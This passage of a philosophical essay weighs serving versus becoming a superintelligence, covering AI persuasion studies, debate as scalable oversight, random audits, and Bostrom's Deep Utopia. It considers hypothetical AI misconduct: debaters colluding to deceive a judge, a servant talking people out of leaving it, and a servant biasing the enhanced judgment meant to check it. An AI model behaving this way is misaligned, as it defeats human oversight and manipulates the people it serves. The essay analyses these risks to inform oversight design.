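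Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the unrelated chat did. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, and the researchers had paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

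The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours to study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved to 9.7 points but were still 4.1 points behind. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at a debater's speed and length. Without those limits, it had answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

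Its advantage therefore seems to have come largely from how many factual claims it could make, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

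When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. This is somewhat reassuring about opinions but less so about contracts, because someone who signs one right after the conversation is still bound by it months later. A waiting period before signing would help, though we can't tell from the study how long it should be. Making the servant write slowly and briefly might also help, but even the slowed AI was as persuasive as a coached debater.

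The participants were also talking to strangers, and the researchers point out that an AI might have no advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts. The patient's sister might be more persuasive than a debating champion. But a superintelligence that had looked after the patient well for ten years would have earned her trust too, and besides being fast, it might know exactly which of its 37 facts would move her.

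### Checking what one could not have worked out

Persuasion would matter less if people could check a superintelligence's claims for themselves. Many answers are hard to find but easy to check. Someone who doesn't know how to cut a key can still see whether it opens the door. More surprisingly, a weak mind can sometimes check a strong one's answer even when it can't test the answer directly.

In 1985, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a verifier with very little computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however clever, can convince the verifier of a false one except with very small probability.

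A well-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the dots can turn one into the other. With four dots and three lines, a chain and a star are different graphs, because one dot in the star touches all three lines and no dot in the chain does. With thousands of dots, it can be very hard to tell. If two large graphs are the same, a superintelligence can prove it by showing which dot matches which. If it says that they differ, there is no matching to show, but a person can test the claim like this:

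1. She tosses a coin in private to pick one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles the labels on its dots at random and shows the superintelligence the result.
3. The superintelligence tells her which graph she started from.
4. She repeats this with a new toss and a new shuffle each time.

If the graphs differ, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and the superintelligence can always say which. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks like a shuffled copy of the other, so the superintelligence can only guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the graphs differ, although she has no idea how the superintelligence tells them apart.

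The proof works even if the superintelligence is a liar, but only if it can't find out how the coin landed. A superintelligence that ran her house might see the coin through a camera, or predict the output of the program she used to shuffle. It could then pass every round while making a false claim. She therefore needs somewhere private from her servant to use the method.

### Two strong minds and a weak judge

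*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed extending this kind of checking from comparing graphs to answering ordinary questions. Two equally capable AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Each system is trained only to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of her passport herself, because each debater has a reason to point out whatever the other has missed.

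A short debate can settle a large question. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The judge can't count them, so she asks for two totals that add up to it, one for the lower half of the range and one for the upper half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They split that half again, and after about 20 steps they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

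In theory, debate lets a weak judge settle much harder problems than she could alone. A judge who can do only quick calculations can, unaided, judge answers to problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. With perfect debaters, she could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. In the original version of debate, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes versions in which an honest debater needs far less, even against a liar with vastly more.

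Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of a picture identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar competed by choosing the pixels instead, the program sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat in their 2018 paper as a question for experiment.

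### How well debate works

Recent experiments give that claim modest support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. By design, about half the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic. After people read a debate between two copies of an AI model, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, and people could question it, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Someone with one superintelligent servant would be in much the same position as the people with one adviser, unless she could make another superintelligence argue against it.

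Even with a debate, people were wrong more than two times in five. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's votes and gave some votes more weight than others. Among AI judges, debate raised one model's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while another's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. One AI proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI judges. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. To help, it had to be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge had to check its objections. In the other two combinations, the judge treated the criticism as testimony and summarized it without testing it. A patient who hears two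 surgeons disagree could easily do the same, because she has no way to check what they say about her body.

The gap between judge and debaters also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated AI models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven. They estimated that debate would successfully oversee a system rated 400 points above the overseer 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. In most of their tests, however, more intelligent judges did better, while more intelligent debaters were no better at misleading them. But the researchers assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, and they acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

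People can also be swayed by things unrelated to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. Changing only one side's style of argument moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers had picked debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in an average debate, although a superintelligence would also pick whatever worked.

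A correct verdict doesn't remove the problem entirely. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can still influence what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which true things to tell her and how to frame them.

### Questions with nothing to check at the end

The graph proof and the prime count both reduce to a question the judge can answer herself. Suppose she instead asks whether to move to the coast to be near her son or stay in the house she shared with her late husband. Two debaters could correct each other about train times and damp, but they would then be arguing over how much the house ought to matter to her, which doesn't reduce to a smaller question that anyone could look up.

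Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty. They thought a person could easily believe that debate can settle whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, but still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. In particular, they wondered whether argument could move people away from mistaken initial moral feelings.

Questions of value are easier in one respect, because the judge is the expert on her own preferences. A surgeon can't tell his patient whether she would rather have the pain or the scar. On a desire theory, what is good for her depends on what she wants, but a persuasive servant could change her wants. If it talks her into caring less about the house, she will check its advice against her changed values and find it sound. On an objective-list theory, she might be wrong about what the house is worth, but a debate still has no final step at which she could discover the mistake.

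Long, open-ended plans cause a different problem. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A forty-year plan to reform a country's schools depends on thousands of similarly hidden facts, including how children not yet born will turn out. Such a plan also tends to rest on many weak reasons, so finding a flaw in one settles little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, but say that only experiments will show whether this works.

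A cautious client could ask for the forty-year plan in two-year stages, each with results she can see. She would then have to turn down any plan that makes things worse for thirty years before it makes them better, even if it were the best one available.

### Agreeing once, keeping watch and being able to leave

The woman with gallstones consents once. She can't supervise the surgeon or change her mind while she is unconscious, but the operation is over in an hour or two. Service from a superintelligence has no natural end. If she agreed to it at thirty, her consent would have to cover decisions made forty years later that nobody had imagined when she gave it, and it couldn't cover her grandchildren.

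According to *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability*, Appelbaum has argued that tests of capacity should be stricter when a decision is likely to have more serious consequences. On that view, a person could agree with almost no thought to let a superintelligence cook her dinners for a week, but she would have to show much greater capacity before giving it permanent control of the power grid. This seems right, but a stricter test of her capacity doesn't make what the superintelligence tells her any more reliable.

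Supervision could make up for some of what an owner didn't know when she consented. A homeowner who visits her builders every day catches mistakes while they are cheap to fix. A superintelligence might make decisions far faster than anyone could read them, but random checks can still be effective if it can't predict them. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions a year and acts against its owner's interests in 500 of them. If she checks a random 1% and can recognise a bad decision, the chance that she misses all 500 is less than one in a hundred. But if it makes only one bad decision, which could be enough to ruin her, she has a 99% chance of missing it.

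People need to know less to leave a servant than to supervise one. They can sack a solicitor because they are unhappy with how things are going, without being able to say what he did wrong. Some of the tests that *Assessment of decisional capacity* reviews check that patients know they can refuse treatment and understand the risks of refusing. A right to leave could therefore protect people who can't follow the servant's reasoning at all.

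The option to leave would protect people only if the servant had to let them go, which is the problem of domination again, and if they could manage without it. If no human had set a bone or run a waterworks for fifty years, leaving might be more dangerous than staying with a servant they had come to distrust. A town that wanted to keep the option open would have to practise living without the superintelligence, perhaps for a month each year, though this would probably make some residents keener on it than before.

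A servant that wanted to stay could also try to talk people out of leaving, so they could write down in advance what would make them leave, such as a certain number of broken promises, and give copies to friends. This is a sensible precaution against a persuasive person, and it might work against a superintelligence that couldn't persuade the friends too.

### When the servant designs the enhancement

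Someone tired of checking a servant whose reasoning she can't follow may decide to become as intelligent as it is, so that she no longer needs to trust it. But if superintelligent machines arrive before enhanced people, the servant may be the only one able to design her enhancement, and she would have to trust it to do that.

Letting the servant enhance one's mind is riskier than having a gallbladder out, because the patient has to use her new mind to look for any faults the servant left in it. After a botched gallbladder operation, her judgment is still intact and she can complain. But if the servant made her slightly too ready to believe what it says, she would study its plans with enormous intelligence, find them excellent, and consider the operation a success.

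Her friends could test some of the results. If the servant promised her a better memory, they could read her a list of 500 words and ask her to repeat it the next day. They could also give her mathematical problems whose answers are easy to check. But they could not learn from her scores whom she now trusted or what she now cared about.

Moderate steps with pauses, which Blackford recommends, would give her a better chance. Each step would make her a little better at examining the design of the next. Engels and colleagues study a similar arrangement for machines, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so small risks add up. If each of 50 steps had a 99% chance of leaving her judgment sound, and failures were independent, the chance that all 50 would succeed is about 60%. Failures might not be independent, since a fault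 at step three could make her worse at examining the 47 steps that followed.

She could also ask people who stayed human, such as her brothers, to monitor her, and give them a veto over each new step. They would notice if she turned cruel or stopped asking after their children. After enough steps, though, they would understand her no better than they did the servant. A rival superintelligence could look for faults in the design, as in a debate, but her brothers would have to judge which machine was right, and the two might be working together.

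A servant able to rebuild a person's mind would have no need to trick her if nothing restrained it, because it could already do whatever it liked with her. But suppose that, to keep her safe, engineers had built it so that it could never act without her approval. If it wanted anything she would refuse, only her judgment would stand in its way, so it would have a reason to trick her when she asked it to redesign that judgment.

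## Deep Utopia: purpose when self-improvement takes no effort

Suppose instead that the servant is honest, and that a woman asks to become as intelligent as it is. The operation goes perfectly and she gets her wish the next day, but it still isn't obvious what she would do after that. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) raises this problem for humanity as a whole. He asks what people would have left to live for if they built superintelligence safely and used it well.

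Bostrom calls such a world "solved". No practical purpose in it requires human effort, a condition he calls post-instrumental. It may also be "plastic", meaning people can reshape nearly anything, including themselves. Autopotency is his term for the power to change one's own body and mind at will. Someone with enough of it could lose her fear of heights and learn to speak Italian in a single day.

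In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Bostrom compares people to insects, whose soft insides keep their shape only because of their hard shells. The things people have to do, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, have always been a shell for human lives. He wonders what would give a life its shape without them.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

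Losing a job to a machine is a fairly familiar kind of redundancy, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom regards it as a relatively superficial problem. Schools could prepare children for conversation, sport and the arts instead of employment. A review on GreaterWrong cites Bostrom's examples of retired people and children, whom people don't generally pity for being out of work.

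Deep redundancy affects hobbies as well. A retired man may swim every morning both because he likes the water and because it is good for his heart. In the world Bostrom imagines, tiny robots could condition his body while he slept, and the swim would do his heart no extra good. He could still swim for pleasure, but he would have lost the reason that may have got him out of bed on cold mornings.

Learning would also stop requiring effort if a machine could edit knowledge directly into the brain. Bostrom thinks this would be very hard. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he explains that the machine would have to read the settings of perhaps trillions of synapses and work out what they encode. It would then have to find and physically make changes that added the new skill without damaging old ones or altering the person's character too much. Until a mature superintelligence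 can do that, people will have to keep learning by reading and thinking. After that, a student could still take an Italian class because she enjoyed it, but she wouldn't need it to learn the language.

Parenting is the most disturbing case. A superintelligence could build a substitute parent that never lost its temper or gave bad advice. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's conclusion that you might then be "slightly harming your child" whenever you did the job yourself. Much of what parents do is small-scale, such as changing nappies. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, who is less sure than Bostrom, suggests in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that the value of helping each other might outweigh doing such tasks a little worse than a robot. Bostrom gave Bi a similar reason for keeping the real parent. A replacement would break off an existing relationship between two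 people, which would be a loss even if nobody noticed the switch.

### Growth is one more request

Deep redundancy may also be a problem for people who become superintelligent. A swimmer who feels useless because something else does everything better might want to become something that does everything better himself. But in a plastic world he would get his new mind just by asking for it. Walker argues for growth by comparing a person who stays as she is to a gifted pianist who never practises. That argument fails here because growing would take no effort.

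The new mind would also have little useful work to do, because other superintelligences would already have cured the diseases and settled the scientific questions that people cared about.

Growth would help with parenting, though. A mother who asked for the robot's patience and knowledge would no longer harm her child by raising him herself. She still wouldn't be indispensable, but she could raise him without feeling guilty about it. She might need only a moderate enhancement, since being patient with a toddler doesn't require understanding advanced physics.

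Enhancement would also help with what Lederman says he dreads most, which is losing the feeling of being part of a joint human effort. He describes his own research as a backwater, but he has this feeling because he understands enough of what the best scientists and artists are doing. He fears he would lose it even with a gentle superintelligence, which would be as incomprehensible to him as people are to cockroaches. A superintelligent servant could explain its discoveries in simple terms, but he might still understand very little of them. An enhanced person could follow the work. She would have contributed nothing to it, but most people who love science today haven't contributed to science.

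### Pleasure, beauty and things to do

Bostrom's own answer has five layers: pleasure, the texture of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and ties to other people and their culture. Each later layer is meant for people whom the earlier ones leave unsatisfied. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* criticizes the book for never exploring how anything other than humans would fare in a solved world. The layers don't give equal support to a life as a superintelligence and a life served by one.

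Pleasure is the simplest. Bostrom told Greenberg, his interviewer, that it might be the most important single thing in utopia, and that people who sneer at it might change their minds if they could try the pleasures available there. Nobody would have to become more intelligent to feel it, since a person served by a superintelligence could ask for changes only to the parts of her brain that produce enjoyment.

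Bostrom uses "the texture of experience" to mean what a pleasure is about. Most people find intense pleasure in understanding a truth or looking at something beautiful more appealing than the same amount of pleasure from a drug. Growth adds a great deal to this texture. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, imagines enhanced people enjoying art as far beyond present humanity as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. A served human would be limited to art on a human scale, though a superintelligence could make her better art of that kind than anyone has yet seen. She could also travel, and Lederman points out that Olympus Mons on Mars is more than twice as tall as Everest.

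Either of them might eventually run out of things to admire. Bostrom isn't sure whether a person who lived a billion years would exhaust all possible art. A larger mind would have more to enjoy but would get through it faster, so enhancement doesn't clearly make the problem better or worse. Momeyer's point that appetites renew themselves applies too. In a passage Alexander quotes, Bostrom suggests that your 162,330th cup of tea may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier.

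People can also do things simply because they like doing them, such as singing in the bath or walking the dog. Both served and enhanced humans could do this. But some people also want a goal they could fail to reach.

### Golf and crosswords

Bostrom offers artificial purpose, with golf as his example. A golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole, and if she did, she could carry it there. She adopts the goal of getting it there with a club, and that restriction is part of the goal. People in utopia could similarly adopt goals that rule out asking a machine for help.

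The philosopher Bernard Suits developed this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In his fuller definition, a player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as the ball being in the hole. She follows rules that forbid the most efficient means, and accepts them because they make the activity possible. In *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, Yorke (2018) describes Suits as holding that a utopia of games is the "ideal of existence" for humankind, but finds inconsistencies in his position.

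Suits tested the definition on two inhabitants of a world where machines supply everything. John Striver wants to work, so he builds a house by hand although he could have one instantly. William Seeker wants to discover scientific truths that are already stored in computers. He can do so by not looking up the answers, as people do with crosswords. Both men are playing games in Suits's sense, even though carpentry and science don't usually count as games.

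Seeker's method works because the answers are outside his head. If he became superintelligent, he might see the solution as soon as he read the question, as an adult sees that three and four make seven. A human served by a superintelligence can avoid a shortcut by not asking for it, but an enhanced human would find many shortcuts hard to avoid because she would notice them without asking. She could look for harder puzzles, but, as with Agar's chess player, ordinary crosswords would still not challenge her.

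Alexander doubts that sport would survive. He imagines that scientists fully understand weightlifting, so that a computer can predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much she will lift in a year. The contest would then test only who followed the ideal programme most faithfully. If people had robot bodies, the richest person would buy the best one and win. Any rule to prevent this would have to define which advantages were unfair, and he thinks most winners would be the people best at exploiting the definitions.

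This is a serious problem for championships, but less so for ordinary games. Most runners in a city marathon have no chance of winning and can predict their time fairly well, yet they still find the last six miles hard. A club could also agree to use standard bodies, as some sailing races use identical boats. The richest member might object, but if she only wanted to win against worse equipment, the others would have little reason to play with her.

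### What makes a hard thing worth doing

The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in her 2015 book *Achievement* that the value of work doesn't lie entirely in its results. If she is right, games need not be a poor substitute for useful work. On her account, an achievement consists of a difficult process that leads to some product, which the person brings about competently and not just by luck. Difficulty depends on how much effort something takes, so it varies from person to person. Climbing the stairs can be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke. The product need not be valuable in itself, because part of what makes an achievement good is the exercise of the person's will and reason.

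If Bradford is right, becoming superintelligent on request would not be an achievement, since it would take almost no effort, but what the woman did afterwards might be one. She could struggle with a theorem that was as hard for her as a crossword is for her brother. If only the struggle counted, they would be doing equally well. But Bradford also gives weight to reason, and proving the theorem would exercise a far greater capacity for it. An enhanced life could therefore contain greater achievements than a served one, as long as the enhanced person kept finding things that were hard for her.

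She could also make her growth a project by taking it slowly. She would have to turn down a faster route every day, so this would be another artificial purpose, though a larger one than golf.

Lederman offers a reason to think that difficulty matters less than Bradford supposes. In 1873, the British mathematician William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, which he had calculated by hand. He had made a mistake at the 527th, so nearly 200 of his digits were wrong. He also spent years on a table of reciprocals of prime numbers that a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but does not grieve for the loss of calculation by hand, and perhaps few people would. But that doesn't mean Shanks wasted his time, especially if he enjoyed the work.

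### Purposes that other people supply

Bostrom argues that other people can give us a purpose by wanting us to do something ourselves, as the boy in the school play wanted his grandmother there and not a machine. This is his reply to people who think that a goal they made up can't really give them a purpose. Greenberg gave the example of a bride who may feel let down if her sister reads out a wedding speech written by an AI, however good it is. Bostrom thinks traditions often work like this too, because a family hasn't kept up its rituals if it sends robots to perform them.

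In the simplest version, one person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a reason to climb. Alexander finds this gimmicky and thinks a team playing for a community that cares about the result is a more natural example. The pledge seems artificial because its maker has no interest in Everest and only wants to give his friend something to do. The bride's wish is different because she wanted a speech from her sister before anyone worried about purpose.

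Growth could weaken this layer. If the sister is superintelligent, she might compose a perfect speech in a thousandth of a second, and the bride might be no more touched than if a machine had written it. People value a handmade present partly for the time it took. The sister could still give other things that required effort or sacrifice, but she would have to find out what those were.

Religion may suffer even more. Bostrom uses prayer and ritual as examples of things that people can't delegate. Alexander replies that enormously intelligent people might be able to work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, the rituals lose much of their point for believers, and if one is, worship might become a formality. He also asks how anyone could pray with no unmet needs, or atone after editing out the wish to sin. A served human could choose whether to ask her superintelligence if God exists,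 but an enhanced believer might work out the answer without meaning to.

Not everyone needs these purposes. The GreaterWrong review notes that some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose, and argues that Bostrom should have given this more than a brief mention. Someone from such a tradition might see the problem as a product of the Western habit of keeping busy. A person could also use autopotency to stop wanting a purpose, but that would be the surgeon's solution again, and an objective-list theorist would object to it for the same reason.

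### Danaher's two utopias

John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar and philosopher, considered growth as a remedy for redundancy before Bostrom's book appeared. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he welcomes the end of work because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. He worries more about machines taking over the rest of life. They could block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise people's attention and manipulate them. They could also turn people from agents who change things into passive recipients of benefits.

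Danaher compares two responses. In a cyborg utopia, people merge with machines so that they still matter in the real world. In a virtual utopia, they leave the real world's problems to the machines and find challenges in worlds the machines maintain. Danaher defends both but prefers the virtual one, because he thinks the cyborg route's practical and ethical risks make it less attractive than it first appears. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, he argues that a virtual utopia would protect human agency and offer stability, with many different utopias for people to choose between. He also argues that it need not cut people off from reality, because much of what we now call real life is already virtual.

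The case for the cyborg utopia depends heavily on when people become more intelligent. Someone who became far more intelligent while there were still diseases to cure could help cure them, which would give her the kind of purpose that Danaher wants to protect. If she did so after machines had cured everything, she would still have no useful work to do. Someone who wants to become more intelligent in order to be useful therefore has a reason to hurry, which conflicts with the caution she should show before letting anyone redesign her judgment.

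A virtual utopia doesn't depend on timing in this way, and it is open to people who stay human. It is close to what Suits described and has the same weakness for anyone who wants her efforts to matter outside the game.

### Would the world stay solved?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that even superintelligences would have plenty to strive for. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he notes that technology cannot give everyone first place in a race, or give each person control over all the others. Bostrom accepts this and gives the example of two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom underestimates how much such limits matter.

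His main argument is that if minds can copy themselves, and some copy themselves faster than others and pass on the traits responsible, those lineages will spread. Resources can't keep up with that growth. If a settled region expanded in all directions at almost the speed of light, its radius would grow 100-fold and its volume a millionfold between its 100th year and its 10,000th. A population that doubled every century would double 99 times in that period, growing about 6 × 10²⁹-fold. In Schwitzgebel's example, anyone who wanted to turn a mountain into sweets would have to compete with ten thousand other superintelligences that had different plans for it.

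If Schwitzgebel is right, growth could restore purpose. An enhanced person would have equally able rivals, so she would have to work for what she wanted. A served human would also have something at stake, but her superintelligence would do the competing. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect the competition to be hostile, because evolution also rewards cooperation. Even so, a world in which people have to keep growing to hold on to their land is less inviting than Bostrom's. A guardian strong enough to limit copying could prevent this competition, though Schwitzgebel suspects that a future without reproductive competition would be unstable.

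### Meaning without being useful

In a world that did stay solved, people might still worry that their lives meant nothing. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life is one directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. That would be hard for anyone in a post-instrumental world. Bostrom replies that a person can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and he develops his own theory on which this can be enough. An enhanced person could probably appreciate more of what is good, though the hospice nurse of ordinary intelligence would also do well by this standard.

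Hammerton has two main criticisms of Bostrom. Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, but he doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. He also suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, without explaining how to weigh them against it. The second criticism matters for anyone choosing between service and growth. Growth offers more beauty and greater achievements, while staying human keeps crosswords hard and wedding speeches worth having. Without a way to weigh these, nobody can say which life is better overall, and the answer may differ between people.

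Lederman agrees that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that losing such work would be a real loss. But he says that most jobs are bad, and that it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it left you nobody to rescue. He compares the loss to the dying out of dialects in Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his in-laws live. These dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. The old people there are sorry to see the dialects go, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

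### Refusing the shortcut

Artificial purpose depends on people refusing easier ways to get what they want. Alexander's example of Everest suggests that the resulting difficulty is still real. He says that people can already hire a helicopter to the summit, and that everyone knows this is cheating. Those who walk have chosen an unnecessary difficulty, but the climb is just as steep as it would be if there were no helicopter.

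Autopotency makes this harder to maintain. Halfway up, a climber could switch off her tiredness, double her lung capacity or delete her wish to reach the top. If difficulty is a matter of effort, as Bradford says, she can set it to any level she likes. The difficulty she chooses could still be real, just as a dumbbell weighs 20 kilos even though the lifter chose it. But she would have to keep choosing it, and after a while the climb might consist mostly of refraining from changing herself.

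She could avoid this by giving up the controls before she set out. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia's technology doesn't work, and Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book. But a climber in such a zone might fall into a crevasse and shout that she has changed her mind. Rescuing her would mean the danger was never as great as she had wanted, while refusing would mean letting someone die who could easily have been saved. Alexander doesn't settle which would be right. Most difficult things don't need a risk of death, though, and a marathon is just as long with an ambulance at the finish. For these, a device that locked the controls until the evening would probably be enough.

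An enhanced person might have to give up knowledge too. Bostrom suggested to Bi that ignorance could become scarce, and that people might save some mysteries for later, like bottles from a good year of champagne. Alexander imagines zones where people have their memories erased and their IQ lowered to 100, or where someone lives through Napoleon's life without knowing he was ever anybody else. This does involve pretence, because the man wrongly believes that the fate of Europe depends on him. He is in effect in Nozick's tank. And a woman who became superintelligent, found nothing to do, and lowered her IQ to 100 would end up where she started.

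Suits thought that people who couldn't bear to be playing games were the most likely to deceive themselves. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, he predicts that Striver and Seeker will decide their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They will persuade themselves that a handmade house is better than a machine-made one, and that problems the computers solved long ago still need solving. Eventually they will convince everyone else and ban the computers.

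## Bloggs and Haydn: is the enhanced upload still the same person?

Striver and Seeker will still be the same two men whatever they decide about their games, but someone who grows into a superintelligence can't be so sure of remaining the same person.

Bostrom illustrates the problem with Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man, and the composer Joseph Haydn. Even if Haydn has the better life, and Bloggs thinks so too, Bloggs might not benefit from turning into Haydn. He would lose all his memories, goals and skills, and Haydn's personality would replace his own. If those things made him Bloggs, he would cease to exist.

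Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman need not be like this, because a person could gain new abilities without losing what she already has. A longer life is the easiest case. If a scientist planned to switch off ageing in Bostrom's cells overnight, Bostrom might worry that the treatment would go wrong and he wouldn't wake up, but he wouldn't worry that a successful treatment would end his existence. He compares this to a prisoner with one day to live who is pardoned and lives for another 40 years. The prisoner may be stunned to have 14,610 times as long left to live, but he is still the same man.

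Bostrom is less sure about great increases in intelligence or emotional capacity. He gives seven conditions under which the case for remaining oneself is strongest:

- (a) The changes add new capacities or improve old ones, and the person gives up none that she had.
- (b) They happen gradually, over a long time.
- (c) She chooses each step freely and competently.
- (d) She can still use her old capacities from time to time.
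- (e) She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
- (f) She keeps many of her relationships and social ties.
- (g) The change fits the story of her life and her idea of herself.

He doesn't require all seven. People emigrate, change careers and convert to new religions, and he sees no reason to hold technology to a stricter standard. A woman who moves to Peru at fifty and joins a convent may fail (f) and perhaps (g), but she is still the same person.

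A schoolteacher could become an upload by the gradual method, in which devices replace her neurons one at a time. She could then double the upload's capacity 20 times, to 1,048,576 times the original, and still meet most of Bostrom's conditions. A computer has room for all her memories, and she could slow her thoughts for an afternoon to do a crossword. Condition (f) would be harder to meet if her sister and friends stayed human, since she would have to slow down every time she wanted to talk to them.

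Even if she survived the change, it might not be good for her. Bostrom imagines that Mr Bloggs is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against her dearest wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. He might survive the change and still be worse off, because he would have broken the commitment he cared about most. Bostrom calls this a special case, since most commitments don't rule out becoming posthuman.

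### The child who grows up

Bostrom's main defence is that everyone has already been through a radical transformation, since an adult has vastly greater mental powers than she had as a baby. If she still counts as the same person, then so does a posthuman whose change was no more profound than hers. Any test of identity strict enough to rule out the posthuman would also rule out the adult. Bostrom argues that failing such a test can't be a disaster, because nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

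Neither half of this argument settles the teacher's case. A test of identity lenient enough to count an adult as the same person as the baby she once was could still fail someone whose mind had grown a millionfold. And perhaps nobody mourns the baby because she had so little to lose, with no marriage or half-written book. Breaking off from one's earlier self could therefore be terrible at forty even if it is harmless at the age of one.

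Agar has other reasons for thinking the comparison misleading. In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, Danaher (2014) explains that Agar was responding to a version made by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspect that much opposition to enhancement is an irrational preference for the way things are. Agar replies that children acquire their abilities slowly and with practice, whereas an implant might replace the parts of the brain that do mathematics.

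Agar also defines adulthood as the stage at which a person has the mental resources to decide the direction of her own life, and no one has higher authority on her basic values. Parents stop an eight-year-old from getting married or joining the army, however well he argues for it, because his adult self will know better. On Agar's view, an adult who expects radical enhancement is a child again. Her love for her husband and her passion for Jane Austen are provisional until a more intelligent self has reviewed them. Since there are no posthuman parents to guide her, she can't find out what that self will think. If each enhanced self looks forward to a further enhancement, she may never reach adulthood.

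Danaher objects that this comes close to winning the argument by definition, because it defines an adult as someone whose values need no further revision. He also thinks guides would appear as soon as a few people had made the change, though that wouldn't help the people who went first.

*Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (Agar, 2014) makes a simpler point that doesn't depend on the definition. Most children want to grow up. They love their toys but are also excited about doing what their parents do. An adult need not feel that way about becoming posthuman.

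### Bodies and chains of memory

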